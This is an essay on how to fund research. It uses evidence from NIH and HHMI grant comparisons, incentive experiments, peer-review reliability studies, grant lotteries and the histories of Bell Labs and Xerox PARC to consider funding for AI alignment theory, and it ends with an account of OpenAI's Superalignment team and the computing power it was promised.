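Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* describes the trade-off the program initially offered researchers. A MIRA grant lasts five years, while most NIGMS R01s last four. NIGMS promised that it would generally adjust a holder's budget at renewal instead of ending the grant. In return, holders would probably receive less than they could get from several R01s, and at most $750,000 a year in direct costs.

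The first renewals came in 2021. NIGMS (2022) reported that 86% of MIRA grants were renewed, compared with 45.3% of R01s. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, breaks the rates down by career stage:

| Career stage at first award | MIRA renewed | R01 renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 72% | 33% |
| Established | 94% | 48% |

If the overall rates held, someone starting on a MIRA would have an 86% chance of still holding it in the tenth year, after one renewal. Someone starting on a four-year R01 would need two renewals and have about a 21% chance of still holding it, although many scientists hold more than one R01 or can win another. The renewal rates show that NIGMS kept its promise of stability, but not that the research was better, because a lenient renewal policy would produce high rates even if it wasn't.

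FASEB reports that, in an initial comparison, MIRA holders published more and attracted more citations than similar R01 holders, and that the difference in papers per year was statistically significant for established investigators. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from the rest of the NIH, which probably left them more time for research. But they had volunteered to exchange money for stability, and may differ from scientists who didn't. Their higher number of papers also isn't evidence that they explored more.

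MIRA is evidence that a government agency can evidently run flexible funding for hundreds of good but ordinary laboratories, even if it can't reproduce HHMI's results with them. NIGMS made 651 awards between 2016 and 2018, about nine times the total number of HHMI appointees in the study's three groups. It accepted between half and three-quarters of established applicants and roughly a third of early-stage ones.

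### Many small grants or a few large ones

Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) used data on 182,810 Japanese grants in biology and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013 to compare how often recipients of different-sized grants worked on emerging topics. They identified topics by the keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. For each keyword and year, they counted appearances from the year before to two years after, then calculated the share that fell in the last two of those four years. A keyword in steady use scores 50%, while one that appears 5, 10, 40 and 45 times scores 85%. They called the top 5% "emerging".

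Researchers with bigger grants each produced more emerging keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Total output rose in line with total spending for grants of up to 5 million yen (about $45,000 at typical exchange rates of the period), but lagged behind spending for larger grants. For emerging keywords that became at least ten times as common within a decade, the average researcher's output rose with grant size only up to 50 million yen. Ohniwa and colleagues conclude that many small grants to a wide range of researchers are the better investment.

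The method favours small grants, however. It counts every paper that carries the recipient's name and institution, regardless of what funded it. Someone who would have written ten papers anyway looks ten times as productive per yen on a grant of 2 million yen as on one of 20 million. The method also leaves out papers by other team members, who are more numerous on large grants. Japanese grants don't pay the lead researcher's salary, so a small grant goes to someone who already has a secure job. A grant of the same size could not support an alignment theorist who has no other post.

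Recipients of a scheme called Specially Promoted Research had produced the most successful keywords before the funding began, which fits the objection to the HHMI study. A funder that selects people at their peak should expect some decline afterwards, even if the money helps them.

In another Japanese study, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) compared competitive project grants with block funding, which universities receive as a lump sum and distribute themselves. They found that early-career researchers did less novel work on project grants than on block funding. An early-career researcher with block funding doesn't have to persuade a panel that an unusual idea will work. This finding is also a correlation, but it concerns researchers without an established reputation, whom HHMI seldom appoints.

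### Person, amount, duration and freedom

These schemes differ from ordinary grants in up to four ways at once: how the funder chooses the researcher, how much it pays, how long the funding lasts, and how free the researcher is to change direction.

| Comparison | Choice of person | Amount | Duration | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI and NIH prize winners | Very different | Probably more for HHMI | Much longer for HHMI | Greater for HHMI |
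| Pioneer Award and matched R01s | Different | About double for Pioneers | Similar | Greater for Pioneers |
| MIRA and R01s | Partly self-selected | Often less for MIRA | Slightly longer, with much likelier renewal | Greater for MIRA |
| Large and small Japanese grants | Stronger records on large grants | Very different | Broadly similar | Mixed |

Duration can't explain the Pioneers' lead over the matched R01 holders, since both had about five years of funding. Pioneers and HHMI investigators both had freedom and plenty of money, but HHMI investigators could expect much longer support, with a median of 16 years according to Nintil. The experts rated the HHMI investigators' work only slightly higher than the Pioneers', so the extra decade may have added little. However, the HHMI investigators were younger, and the evaluation may have come too early to capture the slowest work.

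More money can't easily explain why MIRA holders published more, because many of them had given up the chance of more funding. The remaining possible explanations are stability, freedom, and differences between the researchers who volunteer for the award and those who don't. The Japanese data suggest that returns diminish as grants get larger, but they exaggerate how fast.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of choosing particular people. In each one, the funder selected the scientists or they selected themselves, so the results could partly reflect who they were. The effect of freedom is nearly as hard to isolate, because freedom always came with either more money or more stability. The evidence is consistent with good scientists doing well when given freedom, but it doesn't show that freedom makes a given scientist better.

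Funders have missed opportunities to compare funding people with funding projects. The NIH pays about 1,200 of its own lead scientists without asking them to apply for grants, but Azoulay and Danielle Li wrote in a 2020 review, quoted by Nintil, that they knew of no evidence on how this compares with funding outsiders. Canada's health research agency put about $100 million of its $600 million a year into seven-year grants to people. It then decided to end these grants because the money was unevenly spread by gender, field and institution. Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

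### What changes for alignment theory

HHMI chooses researchers late, after universities have trained them, the NIH has usually given them grants, and other scientists have cited their work. Project funding thus supplies much of the evidence HHMI relies on. Few researchers in alignment theory have comparable records, so a funder who copied HHMI's terms would have to choose people without that evidence. The early-stage MIRA is a closer model because it backs people near the start of their careers and can reduce their budgets later.

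A cautious funder might instead make many short awards and continue only the promising ones. Nintil cites a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which this strategy produces the most breakthroughs. But the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, whereas early reviews would discourage researchers from proposing slow ones. A funder could combine the two approaches by using short awards to get to know researchers, then offering long awards to those whose thinking proves sound, before they have a major result.

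The four ingredients also differ in importance between biology and alignment. Biologists need equipment and staff, so even tenured ones must keep applying for grants. Nintil notes that, by one account, tenured academics with modest needs could mostly work on whatever they liked before about 1970. Alignment theorists who need little computing power are in a similar position, since a salary gives them most of the freedom they need. But an independent alignment researcher who loses a grant may have to leave the field, whereas a tenured biologist would still have a job. The duration of funding therefore probably matters more in alignment than these comparisons suggest, and the amount matters less. Alignment funders could copy HHMI's two years of support after a failed renewal fairly cheaply.

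HHMI's second review, when results begin to count, would be harder to copy. The HHMI study could use citations because biology is a large field where most citations come from strangers. In a field of a few dozen people, citations can reflect friendship or fashion, and newly popular keywords would be an even worse measure. Expert ratings like those in the Pioneer evaluation would transfer better, but alignment theory does not have 94 independent experts.

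Alignment theory is also too small for a conventional trial of its own. Suppose one researcher in ten produces something important within five years on ordinary funding terms, and one in five does so on long, flexible terms. A trial would need about 200 researchers on each set of terms to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the field has far fewer. Funders could more easily find out whether their terms change what researchers attempt. They could ask researchers, as the Pioneer interviewers did, whether they had changed direction and whether they thought they had failed.

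## Experiments and surveys on incentives, peer review and lotteries

The comparisons of HHMI, the Pioneer Award and MIRA could not separate the effect of the funding from the effect of choosing good people. Experiments can separate them, because researchers assign people to different terms at random. But experiments end long before any discovery, so they record how people play a game, what scores reviewers give or what professors say they would do.

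### Five ways of paying someone to run a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each subject ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, its price, and the colour, sugar and lemon content of the drink. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district, but admitted to never having tried another location. The stand could earn more at the school, but only with a different recipe and price, so subjects who changed only the location would earn less at first.

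Ederer and Manso assigned the main groups at random to five contracts. The first paid a fixed wage. The second, ordinary pay for performance, gave subjects half the profits from all 20 rounds. The third, the exploration contract, gave them half the profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failure did not reduce their pay. The other two added to the exploration contract a threat to end the experiment after round ten if the subject's profits had not reached a target, which subjects could reach without exploring. One of these also promised a payment, or "golden parachute", to anyone who missed the target.

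| Contract | Choices of a new location in rounds 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for performance | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same with a golden parachute | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract also produced the highest average profits, even though it paid subjects less than the fixed-wage and pay-for-performance contracts did. Adding the threat of termination removed almost all of its advantage. This experiment directly supports the worry that a make-or-break review after a year will drive researchers back to the known method.

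The evidence for the parachute is weaker. Subjects who had one explored more, but the last column leaves out people whose experiment ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after round ten, the parachute's advantage could have been due to chance. An alignment funder that copies HHMI's two years of support for people it drops has some experimental support for doing so, but not much.

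The fixed wage is the contract closest to a plain salary, which may be all a funder can offer if nobody can judge late success. It seemed to do better than pay for performance, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Subjects on a fixed wage also put in less effort. They spent less time on each decision, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% on the exploration contract. People who have chosen to work on alignment theory probably need less prompting to keep records than laboratory subjects earning about $24 for an hour.

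Subjects might have explored because they took the exploration contract as a hint that exploring was wise. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people both contracts and assigned each person one by die roll. Of those assigned the exploration contract, 69% still ended at the school. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment in Shanghai and Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as under way in March 2026.

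The experiment shows that the terms of pay change how much people explore, but it cannot show how much exploring is worthwhile, because Ederer and Manso designed the game so that a better location existed. Subjects also saw their profits and a customer's comment on the recipe or price after every round, whereas an alignment theorist may wait years for feedback that clear.

### What professors say about longer and larger grants

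For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed American research professors in fields from engineering to the humanities. According to Nature, 4,175 completed the survey. Each professor considered an imaginary grant with randomly chosen features and said how it would affect their research strategy.

Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for money. All these effects were small. According to slides on the survey from the NBER, an American network of economists, professors would use larger grants to expand existing projects and smaller grants to start new ones. That fits the Japanese finding that spreading money over many small grants produced more work on emerging topics.

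Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for longer grants. Professors would give up very little, since they valued money three to four times as highly as duration, according to the slides. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant matter much more through who applies than through how the winners then behave. If so, the success of HHMI's investigators owes more to selection than to the effect of the grant terms on their behaviour.

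The results are harder to apply to people outside universities. A seven-year grant doesn't protect an untenured professor from a tenure decision in year four, so it is unsurprising that it does little to increase their willingness to take risks. For an independent alignment theorist with no other job, a longer grant adds security as well as time, so the survey doesn't show whether duration matters more in alignment than in other fields. It does suggest that a somewhat longer grant won't lead people to take more risks if they still expect to lose their livelihood when it ends.

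These are also only stated intentions. Professors may overstate how bold they would be, or fail to foresee how their work would drift over seven years without interruption.

### How little reviewers agree

If the terms of a grant mainly affect who applies, how the funder chooses among applicants matters a great deal. Most funders ask experts to score proposals. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, describes a test of this method led by the psychologist Elizabeth Pier at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Her team recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement on which applications were better. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to proposals in which they saw more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

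Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but different panels still reached different conclusions. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

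In a larger study that also used NIH proposals, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists score 48 proposals, so that about 26 people read each one. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. The average score of three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, had a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers, and the standard formula then implies that reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, would take 36.

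Reviewers agreed most about the applicant and least about the significance of the research. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged applicants by counting papers and past grants, which would lead them to agree whether or not those counts are a good measure of the applicant.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee object in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant* that Pier's team used only applications that eventually won funding. When all the proposals are good, their quality varies less, so reliability falls even if reviewers are just as accurate. For example, if the quality of all proposals has a variance of 2 and one reviewer's error has a variance of 3, the reliability of a single score is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. If removing the weaker proposals lowers the variance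 in quality to 0.25 and the reviewer's error stays the same, reliability falls to 0.25/3.25, or 0.08.

Real scores show much the same pattern. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 72 applications to an American biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 or 0.43 across all the applications, depending on the statistical method, but low and sometimes zero among the best ones. Reviewers can evidently tell strong proposals from weak ones, even if they can't rank the strong ones. The objection has less force against Forscher and colleagues, because half of the proposals in their study were versions that the NIH had turned down, and the reviewers still hardly agreed.

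In the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found more encouraging average reliabilities, between 0.50 and 0.65. However, stable habits of particular reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing reviewers with unusual habits would achieve little. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. The data are observational, since funders matched reviewers to applications, but they give an alignment funder little reason to hope that more specialised referees will agree.

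### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

A funder can reduce random disagreement by adding reviewers, but this does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

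Because reviewers were assigned at random, Boudreau and colleagues could measure how a reviewer's expertise affects a score. They compared each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The reviewers closest to the subject gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones did, apparently because they noticed more faults. The effect changed steadily with distance. If reviewers had been marking down rivals to protect their own work, it should have been strongest among the nearest competitors.

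A fund that covers both theory and experiments might send alignment theory to the handful of specialists and experimental proposals to a wider pool of machine-learning researchers. Theory may then get lower scores just because its reviewers know more about the subject. A one-point handicap is large when the winning proposals have similar scores. The fund could compare theory proposals only with one another, or adjust each score for how well the reviewer knows the subject.

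The evidence on novelty is weaker because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing other things about it. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They adjusted for the author's record, the topic and the proposal's length, among other things. They had this information only for the 72 proposals from inside the university, which received 689 scores. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored lower. That fifth contains only about 14 proposals, which is limited evidence for such a well-known result.

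Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may also deserve lower scores on average. But a funder of long shots would want to know how good such a proposal would be if it worked, and reviewers don't seem to have expressed this in their scores. They disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others, although novel work presumably has a wider range of outcomes.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue instead, in *Choose Your Moments*, that novel ideas are less likely to win consistently high ratings, so agencies that rank proposals by average score will tend to reject them. A funder who believed this could give some money to proposals that one reviewer loves and another dislikes. In the medical school's competition, however, that rule would not have picked out the novel proposals, because reviewers were just as divided over the rest.

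Reviewers also change their scores in response to other reviewers' scores. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments during real medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw made-up scores attributed to other experts and could then revise their own. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.73 points on average, on scales that ran to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46.

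Part of that gap comes from the design. Reviewers who had given a very high score could only see lower ones, and they had more room to lower their own. Among middling scores, where chance decided whether the made-up scores were higher or lower, reviewers lowered their scores by about 0.66 points or raised them by about 0.50. If an admirer and a critic of the same proposal saw each other's scores and reacted like this, their average would drop by 0.08 points. The bias towards criticism is real but much smaller than the general tendency to move towards other people's opinions.

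The reviewers' comments suggest that those who learn others were harsher go back and look for weaknesses they missed. When reviewers saw lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, often to add a weakness, compared with 62% when the other scores were similar to their own. The effect might well be stronger in a small field where everyone knows who the respected critics are than in an anonymous experiment. An alignment funder can easily guard against it by collecting and keeping every reviewer's independent score before any discussion.

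### The case for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. Hamilton reports that Pier's team suggested such a scheme, and Forscher and colleagues call it intriguing. Forscher and colleagues also mention simulations in which it speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked, although these results depend on the simulations' assumptions about reviewers.

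Peer review scores do little to predict which high-scoring grants will be most successful. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this relationship was due to the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, scores identified the more successful of two grants about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The NIH usually sets its funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%, where scores are least informative. Even the result for the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations.

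Low reliability alone does not justify a lottery, however. In the example above, with three reviewers per proposal, funding the better-scoring half of the whole pool raises average quality by 0.92 points over a random draw, a large gain given how inaccurate the reviewers are. If the funder has already removed the weaker proposals, leaving a variance in quality of 0.25, funding the better-scoring half of the remainder adds only 0.18 points. A lottery among the remaining proposals therefore loses about a fifth as much quality as a lottery over the whole pool.

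A lottery then needs benefits that justify that small loss. One possible benefit is variety. If reviewers share a distaste for unusual work, ranking near-equal proposals will raise quality slightly but consistently remove the most unusual ones, while a draw will keep some of them. A lottery may also save reviewers and applicants time. But Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, points out that effort spent competing for grants need not be wasted if it also serves the public good. Writing a proposal can force a theorist to state a vague problem precisely, and a lottery with a low bar would give theorists less reason to write proposals well.

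Several funders now use lotteries. Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has let its panels draw lots when they can't separate proposals at the funding line, and the British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022. Britain's Metascience Unit, which the government set up in 2024 to run experiments on science funding, has also produced evidence on partial randomisation, according to IFP, an American think tank. Trials like these can quickly show whether a lottery changes who applies, who wins and how long reviewing takes, but it is too early to tell whether it leads to better research.

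### Whether alignment theory has a usable threshold

A partial lottery depends on reviewers' judgement of which proposals should enter it. If reviewers can't apply the threshold consistently, the result depends on chance twice, first in the choice of reviewers and then in the draw. In biomedicine the threshold seems to work reasonably well. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of the agreement on poor applications would arise by chance, because two reviewers who each rejected 90% of proposals at random would both reject 81% of them. But the result fits the evidence from Erosheva and colleagues that reviewers can tell weak proposals from strong ones.

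Alignment theory partly has such a threshold. Competent reviewers could probably agree on whether an applicant understands earlier work and has stated a problem clearly enough for someone to notice progress on it. For example, they could reject a proposal on debate that ignores the obfuscated arguments problem. They could also sometimes check a preliminary proof.

Reviewers would find it much harder to agree on whether the research is relevant to the AI systems that companies will build. Relevance corresponds to significance, the criterion on which the NIH's reviewers agreed least, and it matters more than anything else in an alignment proposal. If the threshold for entering the lottery leaves relevance out, the lottery will fund a good deal of sound mathematics that has nothing to do with alignment, but including it will make the result for an agent foundations proposal depend on its reviewers'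 school of thought.

Suppose 40 proposals pass a test of soundness, eight of them would turn out to matter, and the funder can afford ten. A lottery will fund two of the eight on average. Reviewers with a poor sense of relevance will average three if 30% of their choices matter, compared with 20% under the lottery. Even weak judgement is worth using here, because proposals that are equally sound may differ enormously in value. The lottery does better only if the reviewers' judgement of relevance is worse than chance, which could happen if they all favour familiar agendas.

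For alignment theory, a lottery looks most useful for breaking ties after reviewers have judged relevance as well as they can. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) discusses the advantages and pitfalls of partial lotteries, and emphasises staged grants as a way to use money well. A small first grant would let a funder judge relevance from a year of actual thinking instead of guessing. The lemonade experiment suggests this is risky, because the possibility of being refused the second grant works as a threat of termination.

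Drawing lots would also give funders the fair control group that every comparison of people-based and project-based funding lacked. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by chance, so a funder who tracked both could find out what the grant had changed. The small size of the field is again a problem. Even with 20 winners and 20 losers a year, a fund would need ten years to reach the 200 in each group that a trial measuring important discoveries would need.

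## Industrial research laboratories and alignment teams inside AI companies

Histories of industrial laboratories cover periods long enough for a theory to become a technology, whereas experiments on incentives last about an hour and even the better comparisons of grants cover little more than a decade. Supporters of patient funding often point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. AI companies employ their alignment researchers on salaries, close to the engineers who build the product, as Bell Labs did with its researchers, but the commercial conditions are very different.

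### How Bell Labs worked

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on research by Bell Labs. If Bell Labs found something useful for telephones, AT&T already owned the factory to make it and the companies to buy it.

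Regulation helped keep AT&T's research funding steady. Regulators set telephone charges so that AT&T could recover its costs and earn a fair return on its capital. If a company has $10 billion of capital and may earn 7% on it, its profit is $700 million whether it spends $50 million on research or nothing, because its customers cover the cost. An unregulated company that cancelled the same research would keep the $50 million. In practice, regulators adjusted charges slowly and sometimes disputed costs, but AT&T's managers still had less to gain from cutting research than most managers do.

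When AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which parts of science would help with electrical communication. The company therefore had the laboratory do basic science as well as everyday engineering, assuming that such a large business would eventually find a use for the results. The first head of research included physiology, psychology and meteorology among his department's fields. By 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees, a third of whom were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the US total.

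The research departments hired people for their ability and didn't attach them to a project, and nobody had to apply for grants. But managers had firm ideas about which problems mattered. Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936, told a young physicist, William Shockley, that he wanted electronic devices to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges. After the Second World War, Kelly set up a group of theorists, experimenters and a circuit engineer, led by Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan, to study solid materials.

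Shockley's design for an amplifier failed. John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were blocking the electric field. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain pursued the idea, and in December 1947 they had a working transistor. Kelly had chosen the problem but left the physicists to work out how to solve it.

Information theory is closer to foundational alignment research, because it began with the right definitions. Two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, started to measure the transmission of information in the 1920s. Claude Shannon, who worked in a mathematics department that advised the engineers, published a general theory in 1948. Engineers had tended to assume that they could keep reducing errors on a noisy line only by sending more and more slowly. Shannon defined the capacity of a line and proved that, at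 any fixed rate below it, they could make errors as rare as they liked.

For a line that flips each binary digit with probability p, the capacity is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) reliable digits for each digit sent. If p is 11%, the capacity is about one half, so two digits sent can carry about one reliable digit. Shannon proved that suitable codes exist but did not supply practical ones, and engineers did not come close to the limit until the 1990s. A funder who had asked for a working product after two years would have been disappointed. But engineers could see immediately that the theorem applied to real telephone lines, while reviewers often can't see how a theorem about alignment applies to real systems.

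### Xerox PARC

Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Like Bell Labs, PARC had money, talented staff and considerable freedom. Within a few years its researchers had built the laser printer, the Ethernet network and the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. Xerox earned a great deal from the laser printer, which was close to its existing business. Other companies, notably Apple, had far more success with the graphical personal computer than Xerox did.

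PARC was across the country from Xerox's head office and copier engineers, and no part of Xerox needed a personal computer the way AT&T's exchanges needed better switches. Xerox also lost its protection from competition in 1975, when it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its copier patents. Competitors then took much of its market. Two laboratories can't establish a rule, but PARC suggests that research freedom produces less for the funder when nobody is waiting to use the results. An independent alignment institute resembles PARC in this respect because it has no models of its own to apply a theorem to.

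### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The American government sued AT&T in 1949, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric but barred it from every industry except telecommunications. AT&T also had to let anyone use its existing patents for free. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

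In the 2020 version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited closely matched patents from other owners. In the first five years, the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies. The semiconductor pioneer Gordon Moore traced the growth of Silicon Valley partly to Bell's liberal licensing and to the people who left Bell Labs to start or join other companies.

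None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, where Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. Inventors in that field could use Bell's knowledge but had nobody to sell to. Alignment researchers outside the AI companies may have a similar difficulty. Few people outside the company that owns a frontier model can try a published method for checking it.

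This is better evidence than most of what historians have on Bell Labs because it has a control group, but it concerns who may use research rather than how to organise it. It suggests that a laboratory's owner may leave much of the value of its research unused. The owner's business also affects what the laboratory studies. Bell shifted its research toward telecommunications once it could operate only in that industry.

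### Why famous laboratories are a poor guide

Few people write histories of laboratories that gave talented researchers freedom but discovered little. Suppose 100 companies run research laboratories, 60 of them give researchers a lot of freedom, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of a great discovery regardless of its policy. About five laboratories will become famous, and about three of those will have given researchers freedom. Someone who read only those five histories could easily conclude that freedom led to the discoveries, although it made no difference. They would also need the records of the other 95 laboratories to find that out.

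Bell Labs looks less unusual when measured by patents. It employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers, and the company that owned it filed about 1% of American patents between 1940 and 1970. Federal investigators reported in 1934 that Bell used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. The laboratory's reputation rests on a handful of extraordinary results, and it is hard to infer from so few what caused them.

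Bell Labs' staff in 1950 included four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, according to Watzinger and colleagues. As with the Howard Hughes investigators, nobody can tell how much of their work they would have done elsewhere. The transistor might also have been invented without Bell, since Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working in Paris, independently built a similar device in 1948.

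Bell Labs' later history is more informative than its fame because it shows the same institution under different circumstances. The 1984 break-up of AT&T ended the protected monopoly that had funded the laboratory. Basic research then shrank under a series of owners, and in 2008 one of them, Alcatel-Lucent, largely withdrew from basic physics. Technology and management also changed over those years, but the history fits the view that Bell's support for long-term research depended on its monopoly.

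### The decline of corporate science

Many other companies also reduced their basic research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) studied large companies between 1980 and 2006 and found that their scientists published less in a range of industries. Changes in publishing habits are unlikely to be the main explanation. Companies derived less value from scientific research over this period, while the value of their technical knowledge, as measured by patents, held steady. Their patents continued to cite scientific papers at the same rate, so companies apparently still needed science but had less reason to produce it themselves.

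In an earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues link the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. These links are correlations, but both are what one would expect from Nelson's and Arrow's arguments.

Universities have done more of the science since then, but Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi argue that they and small firms can't fully replace corporate laboratories. The old laboratories combined several disciplines on the scale needed to solve large technical problems, whereas university findings often need much more work before anyone can use them. If alignment theory moves entirely outside the AI companies, somebody will still have to turn its results into something engineers can apply.

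A 2019 essay on the same subject in Caixin, a Chinese publication, argues that companies are unlikely to bring back the old kind of laboratory by hiring machine-learning experts. According to the essay, quick gains, such as better-run advertising auctions, would hide for a while how hard it is for a profit-seeking company to manage long-term research. AI companies have since become some of the most productive research organisations in the world, so the essay was too pessimistic about corporate research in general. But most of their research improves models that they can sell soon. Alignment theory is a harder test of whether companies can manage long-term research, and OpenAI is the best-documented case.

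### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and set it the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was aligned, and then run it on a very large scale.

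In its announcement, OpenAI treated the problem as one of machine learning and invited engineers with no background in alignment to apply, so the team was not a theory institute. Still, it was an attempt by a leading AI company to work on systems that did not yet exist, and OpenAI publicly promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team's computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back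 its more ambitious ideas.

In a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's computing power at between 1% and 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

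It isn't clear exactly what OpenAI had promised, which gave researchers very little to rely on. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the promise was 5% a year, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due, assuming the percentages refer to the same total. If most of it was to come in the fourth year, 1–2% in the first year would have been on schedule.

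In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever did not go back to work at the company. Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage then became worse because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, though one said that the problem had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. At least eight more safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

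Superalignment had a four-year goal but a quarterly budget, which fell far short of the credible long-term commitment that exploration needs in Manso's model. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before he came to favour an internal team. A company can't easily take back money it has given to an outside body, but it keeps control of computing power it has promised to its own staff.

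Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granted that critics had good reason for scepticism but suggested that moving the researchers into the wider research division might be better than keeping them apart. Bell Labs also put its theorists next to its engineers, but Kelly's physicists kept working on the same problem when they joined a mixed group, whereas Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said that OpenAI would now put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

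### Alignment work in the companies since 2024

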